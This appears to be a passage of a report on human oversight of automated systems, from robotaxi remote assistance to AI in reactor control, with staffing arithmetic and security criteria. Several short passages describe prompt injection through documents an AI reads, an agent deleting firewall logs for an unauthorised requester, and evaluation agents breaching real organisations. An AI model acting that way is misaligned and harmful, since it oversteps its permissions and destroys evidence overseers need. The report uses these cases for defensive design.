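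Suppose a power cut raises the rate to four requests per car per hour, so the fleet makes 4,000 requests an hour. Each operator can clear 80 an hour, so the fleet needs 50 operators. If it has 15, they clear 1,200 requests an hour and the backlog grows by 2,800 an hour.

The backlog does not keep growing at that rate, because a car waiting for an answer makes no new requests. With 1,200 answers an hour shared among 1,000 cars, each car gets one answer every 50 minutes. It spends 15 minutes driving or receiving help and the other 35 waiting. About 600 cars would be waiting after the first half hour, and the queue would settle at about 700 stationary cars.

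The fan-out formula doesn't account for this because it uses averages. In a day with 23 ordinary hours and one hour of power cut, each car makes an average of 1.125 requests an hour. The formula then gives about 14 operators, so a company with 15 would seem to have enough. Fifteen would be enough if the cars' requests were independent, since a busy moment for one car would usually be a quiet one for another, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars send the same request at once.

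Stationary cars can also cause further requests. According to a commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford (Stanford CIS), some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, and clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. Agents cannot easily do this when they take whichever request comes next and each request concerns a single car.

In the example, the company could avoid the queue by keeping 35 more operators on call, which would be expensive for something so rare. It could instead change the software so that each car makes fewer than 1.2 requests an hour, or take more than 700 cars off the road before they get stuck. Waymo's blackout marking is an attempt to reduce requests, and Zoox's policy of reducing availability resembles taking cars off the road. Sharing operators between cities also helps when only one city has a problem, but not when a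 faulty software update affects the whole fleet.

The rates in this example are invented, because Waymo does not publish its own. A staffing criterion should specify the worst hour the operators must be able to handle, and what the machines will do if an hour is worse than that. This would also matter for one operator supervising several reactors, since a grid disturbance could affect all of them at once.

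Ships and warehouse robots offer only limited comparisons. *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems* (Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues, 2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, reports that mobile robots are being deployed rapidly in warehouses, where they often disrupt work by halting when people are nearby. San Francisco had the same problem on a larger scale. Ships respond slowly to commands, so a remote operator may have to keep watching one ship to see whether a correction has worked. That lengthens the interaction time and reduces the number of ships per operator. The paper contains no request rates or response times, so it can't show how large these effects are.

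### A wrong answer in Austin

A remote assistant can answer promptly and still be wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car's software sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

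Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers also passed the bus illegally. But the car had already stopped correctly, and the human check made the outcome worse because the car followed the assistant's wrong advice. This is the reverse of the automation bias experiments, in which people accepted wrong advice from machines.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would not follow dangerous advice. As his office argues, the Austin case casts doubt on this, at least for advice about facts that the software is unsure of. Software can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. It is less able to reject a wrong answer about whether a bus has its signals on, because it requests that answer when its own reading may be unreliable. A safer design might require a second opinion before a "No" allows the car to move, though this would mean longer waits.

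The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also asks whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated image, but neither seems likely. The assistant worked in Michigan, and Markey's report links foreign licences to Waymo's overseas staff. The bus still had its stop arms out when the car passed, so an image from a moment earlier should have shown them too. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

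Waymo had told regulators in December 2025 that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software after earlier incidents with school buses. A software update does not prevent a mistake by a remote assistant. Waymo measures its remote assistants' performance by correctness and handling time. Measuring handling time could encourage haste, though nothing published so far suggests that it did in this case.

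### The regulator's letter of July 2026

On 8 July 2026 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), wrote to driverless vehicle developers across the industry to say it had found a clear pattern of interference with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

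NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called this failure a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. He told developers to focus on fixing it, and promised meetings by the end of the month and enforcement against companies that did not address significant safety concerns. The letter was addressed to all developers, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) considered Waymo the obvious target because it ran driverless services in 11 US cities.

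Morrison gave no count of incidents or rate per mile, so we can't tell from his letter whether the problem was getting worse or only growing with the fleets. He described cars that fail to recognise an emergency, which calls for better sensors and software, but did not mention remote assistance. Some cars in San Francisco had stopped as designed and were waiting for a person to respond, so better recognition of fire engines would not have moved them. Any review of these incidents should establish whether the car had requested help and how long it waited.

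NHTSA is working on tests of how driverless cars behave on the road and hopes to finish the new requirements before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A track test of one car could show whether it moves aside for an ambulance, but not what happens when 800 cars need help on the same evening.

### What the companies' records leave out

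None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often their cars need remote help. May Mobility argued that companies measure this differently, so the figures could mislead. Waymo called its rate a trade secret and added that the raw number is a poor measure of how well its cars drive. The concern about raw counts has some merit. A car that requests help early, as a precaution, makes more requests than one that does so only when it is stuck, and publishing a simple count could push companies to make their cars request help less often.

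But without any rate, outsiders can only set rough limits on how often agents answer requests. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, while Waymo's cars make about 400,000 trips, or about 34 per agent-hour. If an answer took 45 seconds, as in the example above, each agent could give at most 80 an hour, or about 2.4 per trip. The true figure could be far lower. More useful numbers would be the share of requests that need an answer, the longest waits in the busiest hour and the share of wrong answers, which Waymo should be able to estimate because it already checks samples of its agents' work for quality.

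Waymo counted 1,593 long stops during the power cut but did not give the number for a normal Saturday, so nobody outside the company can tell how many the power cut caused. Dividing the stops by the 7,000 signal crossings would not give a failure rate, because some stops happened elsewhere and a car that waited ten minutes at a dark signal may still count as having crossed it. The California regulator's definition leaves out stops shorter than two minutes, although a 90-second stop can delay an ambulance. Waymo initially claimed that even the total was confidential, and at the March hearing it declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

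The city's records have gaps for a different reason. SFMTA says its staff put moving people ahead of filling in reports, so the 42 incidents are an undercount. The city documented at least four cases in which first responders moved a stranded car, while Waymo knew of two. Both sides' records are incomplete, so they are more useful together.

The best-known safety figure comes from Waymo, which reports that over 127 million miles its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. The company calculated this itself, but crashes are harder to overlook than delays. If the figure is right, it is strong evidence that the cars and their human helpers together are safe in ordinary traffic. It does not measure how much the helpers contributed, or how they would perform on a day when thousands of cars needed them.

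Near misses involving remote assistants are the hardest to find. Markey asked each company about crashes and near misses involving remote assistance. Motional said it had none, Waymo withheld the information as confidential, and Aurora replied that its staff do not operate the trucks. The Austin case became public in a city where school buses carry cameras that film passing cars and the school district reports violations. If the same assistant had wrongly told a car to cross an empty junction, no outside camera would have recorded it.

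Some of this will change in California. A law signed in September 2026 requires the state to publish quarterly statistics for each manufacturer from July 2028, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). The statistics will draw on records of immobilised vehicles, obstructions, crashes and fleet-wide failures. Legal 500's summary does not list ordinary requests for help or wrong answers, so the public may still see an assistant's mistake only when it strands a car or causes a crash.

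## Security of displays, commands and authority

An attacker can falsify displays and records to deceive the people who rely on them, and oversight that works well against faults may fail against an attack. The valve light at Three Mile Island was misleading and the robotaxi companies' records are incomplete, but nobody falsified either to deceive people.

Backup sensors that share a network give less protection against an intruder than against random faults. Suppose a plant measures coolant flow with two sensors, each wrong once in 1,000 demands. If the errors are independent, both sensors are wrong only once in a million demands, and an operator who compares them will catch nearly every fault. But if both sensors use one network, and an intruder has a one in 1,000 chance of controlling it, the intruder can make both show the same false value. The chance that both are wrong is then at least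 one in 1,000, and adding a third sensor to that network would not reduce it.

Unlike a sensor degraded by wear, attackers also adapt to defences. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes software on an industrial control testbed that checked whether readings obeyed relationships that should always hold in the process. The researchers launched 37 attacks, and the software detected 33 (89%). When outside teams attacked in 2016, it detected only 10 of 18 (56%), because those teams used different kinds of attack. With so few attacks, the true rate against outsiders could be from about 31% to 78%. Even so, a plant owner should be wary of a detection rate that comes only from the developers' own tests.

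### Stuxnet and the normal readings

The computer worm Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz by changing their speed while the operators' screens continued to show normal readings.

Extra time would not have helped those operators much, because they had to notice a problem before they could respond, and their screens showed no sign of one. Better training on the same screens would not have helped either. The crew at Three Mile Island at least had high pipe temperature readings that contradicted the valve light, but an attacker who controls the display can remove such contradictions.

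Stuxnet could not hide its physical effects. A centrifuge at the wrong speed vibrates differently, so an instrument not connected to the control network might have revealed the problem. Most public knowledge of the case comes from outside analysts who studied the code, so it is unclear what the operators suspected, or when.

### Five criteria

The control loop used in hazard analysis shows where an attacker can interfere. An attacker can falsify the operator's feedback, send commands in the operator's place or exploit the machine's authority. Cutting the link between operator and machine stops both feedback and commands. If the attacker also erases the records, nobody learns how to prevent a repeat. Each of these attacks calls for a criterion.

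| Criterion | A possible test |
|---|---|
| The operator sees authentic information | Show a crew false readings and time how long they take to find the contradiction |
| Only authorised people can command the system | Send commands from unapproved accounts, devices and documents |
| The machine cannot widen its own authority | Have the AI request an action beyond its limits and check that separate equipment refuses |
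| Loss or corruption of the link leads to a safe fallback | Cut, delay and corrupt the link in every operating state |
| People can reconstruct actions afterwards | Ask an outsider to explain a staged event from the records alone |

A digital signature can prove that a message came from a particular sensor and that nobody altered it on the way, but the message can still be wrong if the sensor is broken. The safety requirement for an independent reading therefore still applies alongside the first criterion.

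The second test includes "documents" because language models take instructions as text. An attacker can hide a command in an email or report that the model reads, a technique called prompt injection. A plant might restrict its control accounts and still let anyone who can submit a maintenance note influence the AI. Software updates need the same protection as commands because one update can change the behaviour of a whole fleet. Participants in a workshop summarised by Morozov and colleagues warned that over-the-air updates create stability and security risks.

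### Do people notice false data?

*Safety vs. Security* (2019), which is about attacks on aircraft systems, summarises two experiments with pilots. In one, pilots lost some of their capacity to monitor the flight when researchers simulated an attack on ground-based navigation, though warnings could reduce the effect. In the other, researchers inserted several attacks into a single flight, using six variants of navigation and flight-management threats. The pilots identified most of the attacks, but they may have become more suspicious after the first one, whereas a real attack would probably follow years without any.

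An attacker can also change what the operator enters. *Hacking in the Blind* (2016) tested whether people noticed such changes on safety-critical terminals. All participants had the same task, but different groups faced different manipulations.

| Type of manipulation | Success with text fields | Success with sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation-driven | 93–96% | 90–95% |
| Element-driven | 37–50% | 6–12% |

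The comparisons covered nearly 1,000 results, and the speed of the manipulation made no significant difference. Because the manipulation's success rate ranged from 6% to 96%, a safety case can't use one figure for how often operators notice tampering. The high rates also suggest that an operator's confirmation is weak evidence that the machine received the right value. The machine could send the value back to a separate display before acting, although the operator would need time to read it.

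People may notice something odd without concluding that it signals an attack. In *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024), one participant, Debora, detected an attack because a gauge behaved strangely. During another attack, she saw an odd rise in temperature but dismissed it because nothing else looked wrong. Another participant, Mara, noticed a gauge behaving oddly but did not consider it a reliable sign of an attack.

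The study involved lay users and gives no detection rates for trained staff, but Debora's reasoning was sensible. Operators are supposed to compare instruments before they act, but if the same attacker controls all the instruments, the comparison will falsely reassure them. A control room test should therefore include an attack in which the main displays agree with one another and only an independent instrument disagrees. The experiments with pilots, terminals and lay users can't predict how a reactor crew would do in that test.

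### What the cyber agencies recommend

In December 2025, nine agencies from the United States and six allied countries issued advice on AI in industrial control. The advice appears in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment.

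The agencies hold humans responsible for safety and advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. They warn that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them. If the AI changes the control logic, they say owners should add points where a person can intervene, for example when a value crosses a safety threshold. They also say that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings.

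The agencies recommend that any process using AI be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should set thresholds for this in advance, and emergency procedures should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. They also prefer that the plant push data out to the AI, so that the AI needs no permanent connection into the control network. This works for an AI that predicts maintenance needs, but one that moves control rods has to send commands into the network, so it needs other protection.

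CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against alternative sensors, including their own senses. Such checks address the weakness that Stuxnet exploited, but they are harder to do from a distance. Staff in a control room hundreds of miles from a reactor can't hear a pump, so they would need an independent instrument with its own link, or a colleague on site.

An attacker who disables the AI could also force operators into manual control, the job they have practised least. Conventional automation seems a better first fallback where the plant has it.

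The agencies tell owners considering software that warns of tampering to compare its false alarms with the base rate of real events. As a rough example, suppose the software checks the plant once an hour, raises a false alarm in 1% of checks and detects 90% of attacks. It will produce about 88 false alarms a year. If a real attack happens once in ten years, it will produce an average of 0.09 true alarms a year, so only about one alarm in 970 will be real. Operators would soon learn to ignore the alarms, so the software would need a far lower false alarm rate or a second check before it interrupted anyone.

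All of this advice is voluntary. The agencies set no general limits for response time, staffing or missed attacks, so each plant has to choose its own.

### Limits on the machine's authority

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), written with help from US, UK, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, covers AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using software tools. It mainly concerns agents based on language models in ordinary IT systems. It recommends using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude running a reactor.

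The recommendations on authority are still useful for industrial control. Owners should prevent agents from changing their own privileges. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. By default, an uncertain agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. This default works only if enough people are available to respond, as the power cut in San Francisco showed.

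An agent can also misuse its legitimate authority. In one scenario in the guidance, a company lets an agent change files on all its devices so that it can install security patches. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both, deleting evidence that investigators might need. Security specialists call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. In a plant, the control system would have to check both the agent's identity and whether the person behind the request may order that action.

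Two disclosures in 2026 illustrate the need for such limits. Anthropic said in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. In August METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during another evaluation. These were software tests rather than industrial control, and several of the agents' tasks involved hacking, so the incidents cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for a controller with one narrow job. But they show that developers can wrongly believe an agent is confined. A plant should therefore enforce the limits with equipment that the AI cannot alter.

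*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021) proposes such an arrangement for robots in hazardous places. A governor, which is simpler and easier to analyse than the machine-learning component, checks that component's output before it reaches any motor or valve. In a reactor, a governor could block any command to withdraw a control rod faster than a fixed speed.

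The governor needs protection too. If the AI can edit the speed limit, the governor adds little protection. If the governor relies on the same falsified power reading as the AI, it may approve a dangerous command that looks safe. A limit on rod speed is less vulnerable to false power readings than a limit that depends on reactor power, provided the governor measures the rod's movement independently.

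The agent guidance also suggests having several agents approve moderate-risk actions and adding a human for high-risk ones. Copies of one model may make the same mistake or accept the same malicious instruction, so their votes are not independent. A simple governor and one attentive person would probably be a better check than five copies of the same agent.

### Lost links and missing records

A machine can detect that a remote link has gone silent by checking for a regular signal, and can move to its fallback when the signal stops. The link may still look healthy if an attacker delays messages or repeats old ones, so the machine also has to check that each message is recent and unaltered.

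*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), by CISA and other US agencies, explains how to apply zero trust, a security approach that gives no user or device access merely because it is already inside the network. Most industrial networks have neither authentication nor encryption. The guide generally gives signing messages priority over encrypting them, because encryption can add delay and complexity. If messages remain readable, an expired certificate also need not stop operations. The guide advises owners to design each part of the network to work without outside connections, which makes it easier to provide a safe fallback when a link fails.

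Attackers can exploit a machine's fallback. If a robotaxi stops whenever it loses its connection, an attacker who disrupts the network could block many streets without taking control of any car. Designers should therefore test what happens when every machine uses its fallback at once, because shutting down a dozen reactors together could leave a region short of power even if shutting down one may be safe.

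Investigators need records to tell an attack from a fault or an operator's mistake. Many older industrial systems keep few logs, and operators sometimes share an account, which makes it hard to determine who gave a command. CISA and its partners want the AI to have its own identity in the logs, distinct from those of people and other machines. The Australian Signals Directorate says that agents should have no write access to logs, and that a person should review any request to delete them. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* calls for Australian government bodies to keep records that connect an agent's actions to an accountable human.

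Logging too much can make important entries hard to find, especially when the logs are repetitive. Agents may respond differently to the same request, so rerunning an event may not reproduce what happened. The records should include the inputs the AI received, the commands it gave and what the operator's screen displayed at the time. Without a record of the screen, an investigator might blame an operator for ignoring a danger that the display had hidden.

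### Twelve seconds to log in

The second criterion can conflict with safety, because proving one's identity takes time. In the earlier example, a fault caused damage after 90 seconds and the operator needed 85 seconds on average to respond. A 12-second login after the fault appears brings the total to

$$85 + 12 = 97 > 90$$

The average operator is now seven seconds late. If the standard deviation of response times is still 10 seconds, the share of operators who miss the deadline rises from 31% to about 76%. The deadline would have to be about 120 seconds to bring that share below 1%.

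The table compares this login with three alternatives. It assumes that an emergency account takes three seconds to open and that an operator who only has to stop the process needs 45 seconds: 20 to detect the problem, 10 to judge that the plant is unsafe, 10 to decide and 5 to press the button.

| Arrangement | Average response | Miss the deadline | Main security weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in after the fault appears | 97 s | 76% | A stolen password still works |
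| Use an emergency account | 88 s | 42% | An intruder may use the account |
| Log in at the start of the shift | 85 s | 31% | Someone else may use the open session |
| Press a local stop that needs no login | 45 s | Far below 1% | Anyone who reaches the button can stop the plant |

Logging in beforehand removes the delay, but 31% of operators are still too slow without it. The local stop helps more, because the operator can act before working out what caused the fault. Its very low miss rate depends on the assumed spread. The rate also excludes operators who hesitate to shut down an expensive plant.

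An operator who logs in early must also stay logged in. Many office systems log people out after a period of inactivity, but an operator supervising a reliable AI may do nothing for hours and then find the session closed when a fault occurs. The control room could keep the session open while the operator's badge is in a reader at the desk, and close it when the operator takes the badge and leaves.

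The local stop button works only where stopping is safe and somebody is there to press it. A pilot can't stop an aircraft in mid-air, and a remote operator can't reach a button at the plant. For remote work, the operator would need an authenticated session before taking responsibility for the machine, and the machine would need an automatic fallback if the session failed. The button should only be able to bring the process to a safe state. Restarting the plant, raising a limit or switching off a protection system can require a full login, because those actions are rarely urgent. A full login also suits handback.

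The zero trust guide from CISA and its partners supports this division, though it gives no times. They call emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggest short-lived, strictly audited emergency accounts. They also want temporary access permissions granted promptly, partly because staff who have to wait may bypass the controls.

A plant that still wants the 12-second login can estimate what it costs. It adds about 45 percentage points to the chance of missing the deadline. If such a fault happens once every ten years, the login causes an average of

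$$0.45 \times 0.1 = 0.045 \text{ extra failures per year}$$

or about one every 22 years. The login is worth this cost only if it prevents unauthorised commands that would do equal damage at least that often. Engineers can sometimes estimate the fault rate from operating experience, but past attacks are a poor guide to how often a determined attacker will try. A plant that authenticates its operators before an emergency does not have to base the decision on such an uncertain number.

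## Applying one set of criteria to different applications

A 12-second login is a serious delay when a fault causes damage after 90 seconds, but it matters little when a stranded robot can wait an hour for help. In both cases the designer has to compare the time the operator needs with the time the machine can wait. The same criterion can therefore apply to both machines, with a much stricter threshold for the first.

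The table lists nine criteria that this reference derives from the evidence on operators. No regulator or standards body has adopted the set.

| Criterion | What must be true | Measure | Form of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Every function has one holder, and it is clear who monitors whom | Functions with no holder or two; operators' mistakes about who has control | Function allocation, checked by pausing simulator sessions to ask |
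| Information | The operator can tell when the machine is wrong | Share of wrong or missing outputs that operators detect | Trials with right and wrong outputs and an independent instrument |
| Time | The process is back within safe limits before harm occurs | Share of operators who finish in time, counted from the fault | Timed trials with the automation failed |
| Means of intervention | The operator's command works when the machine has failed | Share of commands that take effect, and their delay | Faults injected into the real equipment |
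| Workload | Operators keep up in the worst hour and stay attentive in the quietest | Longest wait for an answer; checks missed in quiet periods | Operating logs, queue simulations, full-length shifts |
| Competence | Operators can do the tasks they rarely practise | Success rate against time since last practice | Unannounced drills without the automation |
| Fallback | The system reaches a safe condition if nobody responds | Share of tests that end safely, and how long the condition lasts | Tests without an operator, including all machines at once |
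| Security | Attackers cannot deceive the operator or command the machine unnoticed | Share of attacks blocked or detected | Attacks by an outside team |
| Records | An outsider can work out what happened | Share of inputs, commands and displays recovered | Reconstruction of a staged event |

Most of the measures are shares or worst cases, because averages hide slow operators and sudden surges in requests.

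### Setting a threshold

A designer can sometimes calculate how reliable the operator has to be. Let $H$ be the number of accidents a year that the owner or regulator will tolerate, $D$ the number of times a year the machine fails in a way the operator must correct, and $q$ the probability that the other safeguards fail too. The operator may then fail with a probability of at most

$$p_{\max} = \frac{H}{D \times q}$$

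Take an AI adviser that wrongly hides an important alarm once a year. A separate protection system fails once in 1,000 demands, and the owner tolerates one accident in 100,000 years. The limit is

$$p_{\max} = \frac{0.00001}{1 \times 0.001} = 0.01$$

so the crew may fail one time in 100. About 300 successes in a row would support that figure at 95% confidence. Without the protection system the limit would be one in 100,000, and the owner would need about 300,000 successes. Nobody can run that many trials, so the owner would have to add equipment. The same is true if the adviser and the protection system share a sensor, because $q$ may then be close to 1.

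Suppose a robot loses its way once a year in an area without people. If the owner accepts losing one robot a decade and has no other safeguard, the operator may fail one time in ten, and 29 successes in a row would be enough.

All these figures are invented. For a real AI system, $D$ is the hardest value to find because AI failure rates are hard to quantify. When $D$ is missing, Lee and White's four-region model can still sort systems roughly by consequence and autonomy.

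### How existing methods scale the proof

The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) tells the agency's staff how to fit a human factors review to a new reactor design. The NRC wrote its older review guidance for large light-water reactors, the type that dominates today's US fleet. Some newer designs may have no traditional control room, and some may need hardly any human action.

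The reviewer first describes the plant, how people will run it and which human actions matter for safety. The reviewer then picks out the features that most deserve review, based on risk, safety significance and uncertainty (for example, where operating experience is scarce). Next, the reviewer chooses which of the applicant's design activities, such as the task analysis, to examine for those features, and selects the standards to apply, a step the NRC calls "grading". Finally, the reviewer combines these choices into a plan with methods, staff and dates.

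For an operating licence under Part 53, the NRC's new licensing framework, the reviewer must examine the function allocation, the staffing plan and the human actions important to safety, unless the underlying requirement does not apply. Even if an applicant claims that no human action is important to safety, the reviewer must check the method behind that claim. The review must also cover any feature for which the applicant wants an exemption. NRC managers approve the review plan, and reviewers must justify to them any substantive changes made later.

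This saves effort on simple designs, but the reviewer chooses what to examine partly from the applicant's own safety analysis, and so could miss a human action that the analysis leaves out. Checking the applicant's method reduces this risk but does not remove it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) instead classifies AI by what it does for its user. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels, which are unrelated to the SAE levels for cars. At Level 0, AI collects and analyses information with no link to decisions. At Level 1, it assists a person who decides. At Level 2, it makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

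EASA's use of "collaboration" can mislead anyone who knows the NRC's four steps. EASA uses the word for Level 2, where the AI may act by itself, but in the NRC's collaboration step a person still acts. A supplier offering a "collaborative" system to both regulators could be describing two different jobs for the operator.

EASA wants the amount of proof to depend on the safety risk and on how much people rely on the AI, rather than being fixed by the level. A tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need qualification if people use the output in safety work without such a check. Applicants describe the system's purpose, its operating limits and the human role, and the authority judges whether the evidence is proportionate.

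For human-AI teaming, EASA asks for a "clear and workable human role" that covers training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. It says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking applicants whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal operations. These aims are sensible, but they set no limit on how long an override may take.

The detailed specifications for Level 1 assistance and Level 2 teaming are still a draft. EASA published them in November 2025 as a Notice of Proposed Amendment and still described them as a proposal in September 2026. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules of each aviation domain. Work on Level 3 is at an earlier stage. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that extends to operations where the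 user is remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August.

Design teams need requirements long before a regulator reviews their system. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), written for MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, groups requirements into ten themes, such as observability, directability and calibrated trust. McDermott and colleagues deliberately worded the requirements in general terms and warn that some may contradict each other, because no single system needs them all.

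The design team decides which requirements apply after interviewing at least three to five experienced people in each job. One general requirement is that the operator can redirect the automation's tasks. For an autonomous telescope, this became two specific requirements: the operator can change the scan pattern, and can redirect the system if it starts to close the dome.

Interviews are good at finding such details. In a trial evaluation of a prototype for controlling unmanned vehicles, McDermott and colleagues learned that a vehicle with a failed sensor would continue until the operator noticed. Interviews are much weaker evidence for a threshold, because people can mispredict their own behavior, as the pilots did with their response to a false engine alert.

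A design team also needs to know which requirements it has left out. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, sorted 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers into six categories and 21 subcategories. They then tested the scheme on 448 more requirements from six fields, including aviation, healthcare and manufacturing, and 412 fit an existing subcategory. The same categories apply in each field, though the mix of requirements varies. If a specification has no requirements in a category, whoever writes it decides what to do about that.

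Some of the subcategories with the fewest requirements cover the situations where operators matter most. Of the 448 requirements, one dealt with recovery from failure, three with starting or restarting the system, and four with overriding it or shutting it down. None required a decision aid to alert its user to problems it could not handle. Mavridou and colleagues call this a genuine gap in specifications.

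The gap is real, but it is smaller in the first set of requirements than in the second. The same four subcategories contain 29 of the first 361 requirements, or 8%, compared with under 2% of the second set. The first set draws heavily on standards, while the second includes nine papers from a single conference on human-robot interaction, where researchers may have had other priorities. The percentages exclude the separate subcategory for a robot's safe mode, which has 18 requirements in the first set and eight in the second.

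ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international technical specification published in 2024, covers the controllability of AI systems. It addresses how people observe a system's state and changes of state, how control passes between the system and another agent, how much time and other resources that transfer takes, and how the system should react to uncertainty during it. It also covers testing. The framework is the same for every kind of organisation that develops or uses AI, so the organisation or the regulator for its field has to set the thresholds. The specification fits the time criterion well because it considers the resources a transfer takes, and a handover that works may still take too long.

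### Three applications

The first system is an alarm adviser that ranks alarms in a reactor control room and hides those it classifies as redundant. The second is a mobile robot that inspects a closed-off part of a plant and calls an operator when it gets stuck. The third is a small, unstaffed reactor at a remote site, which one on-duty supervisor monitors from a distant office.

The thresholds below are illustrative. The success rates for the adviser and the robot come from the earlier calculations, and the other figures are invented.

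| Criterion | Alarm adviser | Inspection robot | Unattended reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Every function has one holder | Every function has one holder | Every function has one holder |
| Information | Crew detects 99.5% of wrongly hidden alarms | Operator detects 95% of wrong positions | Supervisor detects 90% of false readings, with no safety credit |
| Time | 99.5% of responses finish within 10 minutes | 95% of responses finish within an hour | Plant needs no human action for 24 hours |
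| Means of intervention | One button restores the full alarm list | A stop command works whenever the link does | Shutdown command works over two separate links |
| Workload | Crew can handle the full list in an emergency | Operator can handle every robot that calls at once | Supervisor passes random checks throughout a night shift |
| Competence | Quarterly drill without the adviser | Yearly drill in driving the robot by hand | Monthly drill with false or missing data |
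| Fallback | Full alarm list appears automatically | Robot retraces its route or stops | Reactor shuts down and cools itself |
| Security | False alarm data does not deceive the crew | Robot rejects forged commands | Plant rejects forged and replayed commands with nobody on site |
| Records | What the adviser hid, and when | Data stored on board while the link is down | Matching logs at both ends of the link |

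Only the role criterion has the same threshold in all three columns. The other eight keep their wording, but the required success rate, the time allowed or the meaning of "safe" changes. The adviser's crew may fail 1% of the time in total, so the table splits that 1% between failing to detect the problem and responding too late. If each were allowed 1%, the total would be almost 2%.

**Alarm adviser.** If the adviser fails during an emergency, the fallback creates a workload problem because the crew suddenly gets every alarm the adviser had been hiding. The designer therefore has to test the crew with the full list, even though they will rarely see it.

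The proof required also depends on how the adviser hides alarms. If it moves them to a second screen that somebody checks, a person is verifying its output, so the adviser itself might need less proof under EASA's principle of reliance. If it removes them from view, the crew depends on it completely. The second-screen design works only if operators do check that screen, which a simulator trial can measure.

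An NRC reviewer would also check the display against the agency's interface guidelines, which O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) revised in January. The scaling guidance came out in March but still lists the 2020 edition, so the reviewer would have to choose the 2026 edition when selecting standards.

The inspection robot has a close real counterpart in a drone that inspects underground mines, described in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026). Satellite positioning does not work there and the radio signal may fail, so the project focused on getting the drone to retrace its path and land safely. Its engineers analysed hazards, derived safety requirements and looked for failures that could occur together. They then tested the drone in a laboratory and in a simulated mine with obstacles, including people.

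An operator can do nothing while the signal is down, so a drill or a better display would not make up for a poor fallback. The safe condition also depends on the machine. A wheeled robot can usually stop where it is, but a hovering drone has to land before its battery runs out. In a mine, a collision could at worst cause a fire or explosion. If either machine keeps working near people, a lost robot is no longer the worst outcome, and the one-in-ten allowance no longer applies.

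**Unattended reactor.** The NRC expects that some new reactors may need few or no operators on site, and that some may rely on no credited human action. The arithmetic of a single supervisor supports a design of that kind. Suppose the link works 99.5% of the time and the supervisor is at the desk 98% of the time. If the two are independent, both are available for

$$0.995 \times 0.98 \approx 0.975$$

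of faults. At least 2.5% of faults would therefore get no prompt response, however skilled the supervisor. That already exceeds the 1% allowed to the control room crew. A second supervisor would help with absences but not with the link.

Safety has to depend mainly on the fallback, which must last until a technician can reach the site, even in bad weather. If the trip takes six hours in good weather, a safe condition that holds for six hours is too short. The supervisor can still help, for example by noticing a slow fault days before it matters, but the safety analysis should not depend on that help. A reviewer would also want to see the staffing plan, because keeping one supervisor on duty requires several people in rotation. The NRC issued separate guidance on staffing plans in March 2026.

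### Does evidence transfer between domains?

The main objection to shared criteria is that evidence from one domain proves little in another. Takeover times from driving simulators don't help set a time limit for finding a leak in a reactor. Even within nuclear power, the NRC warns that the assumptions behind its existing human factors guidance may not be valid for a new reactor.

Evidence can also fail to transfer within a single project. Farrell and colleagues describe how engineers checked a robot arm for capturing space debris against 20 requirements, in simulation and on a physical test rig. The limitations of the real hardware caused problems for some requirements that had appeared to be met in simulation.

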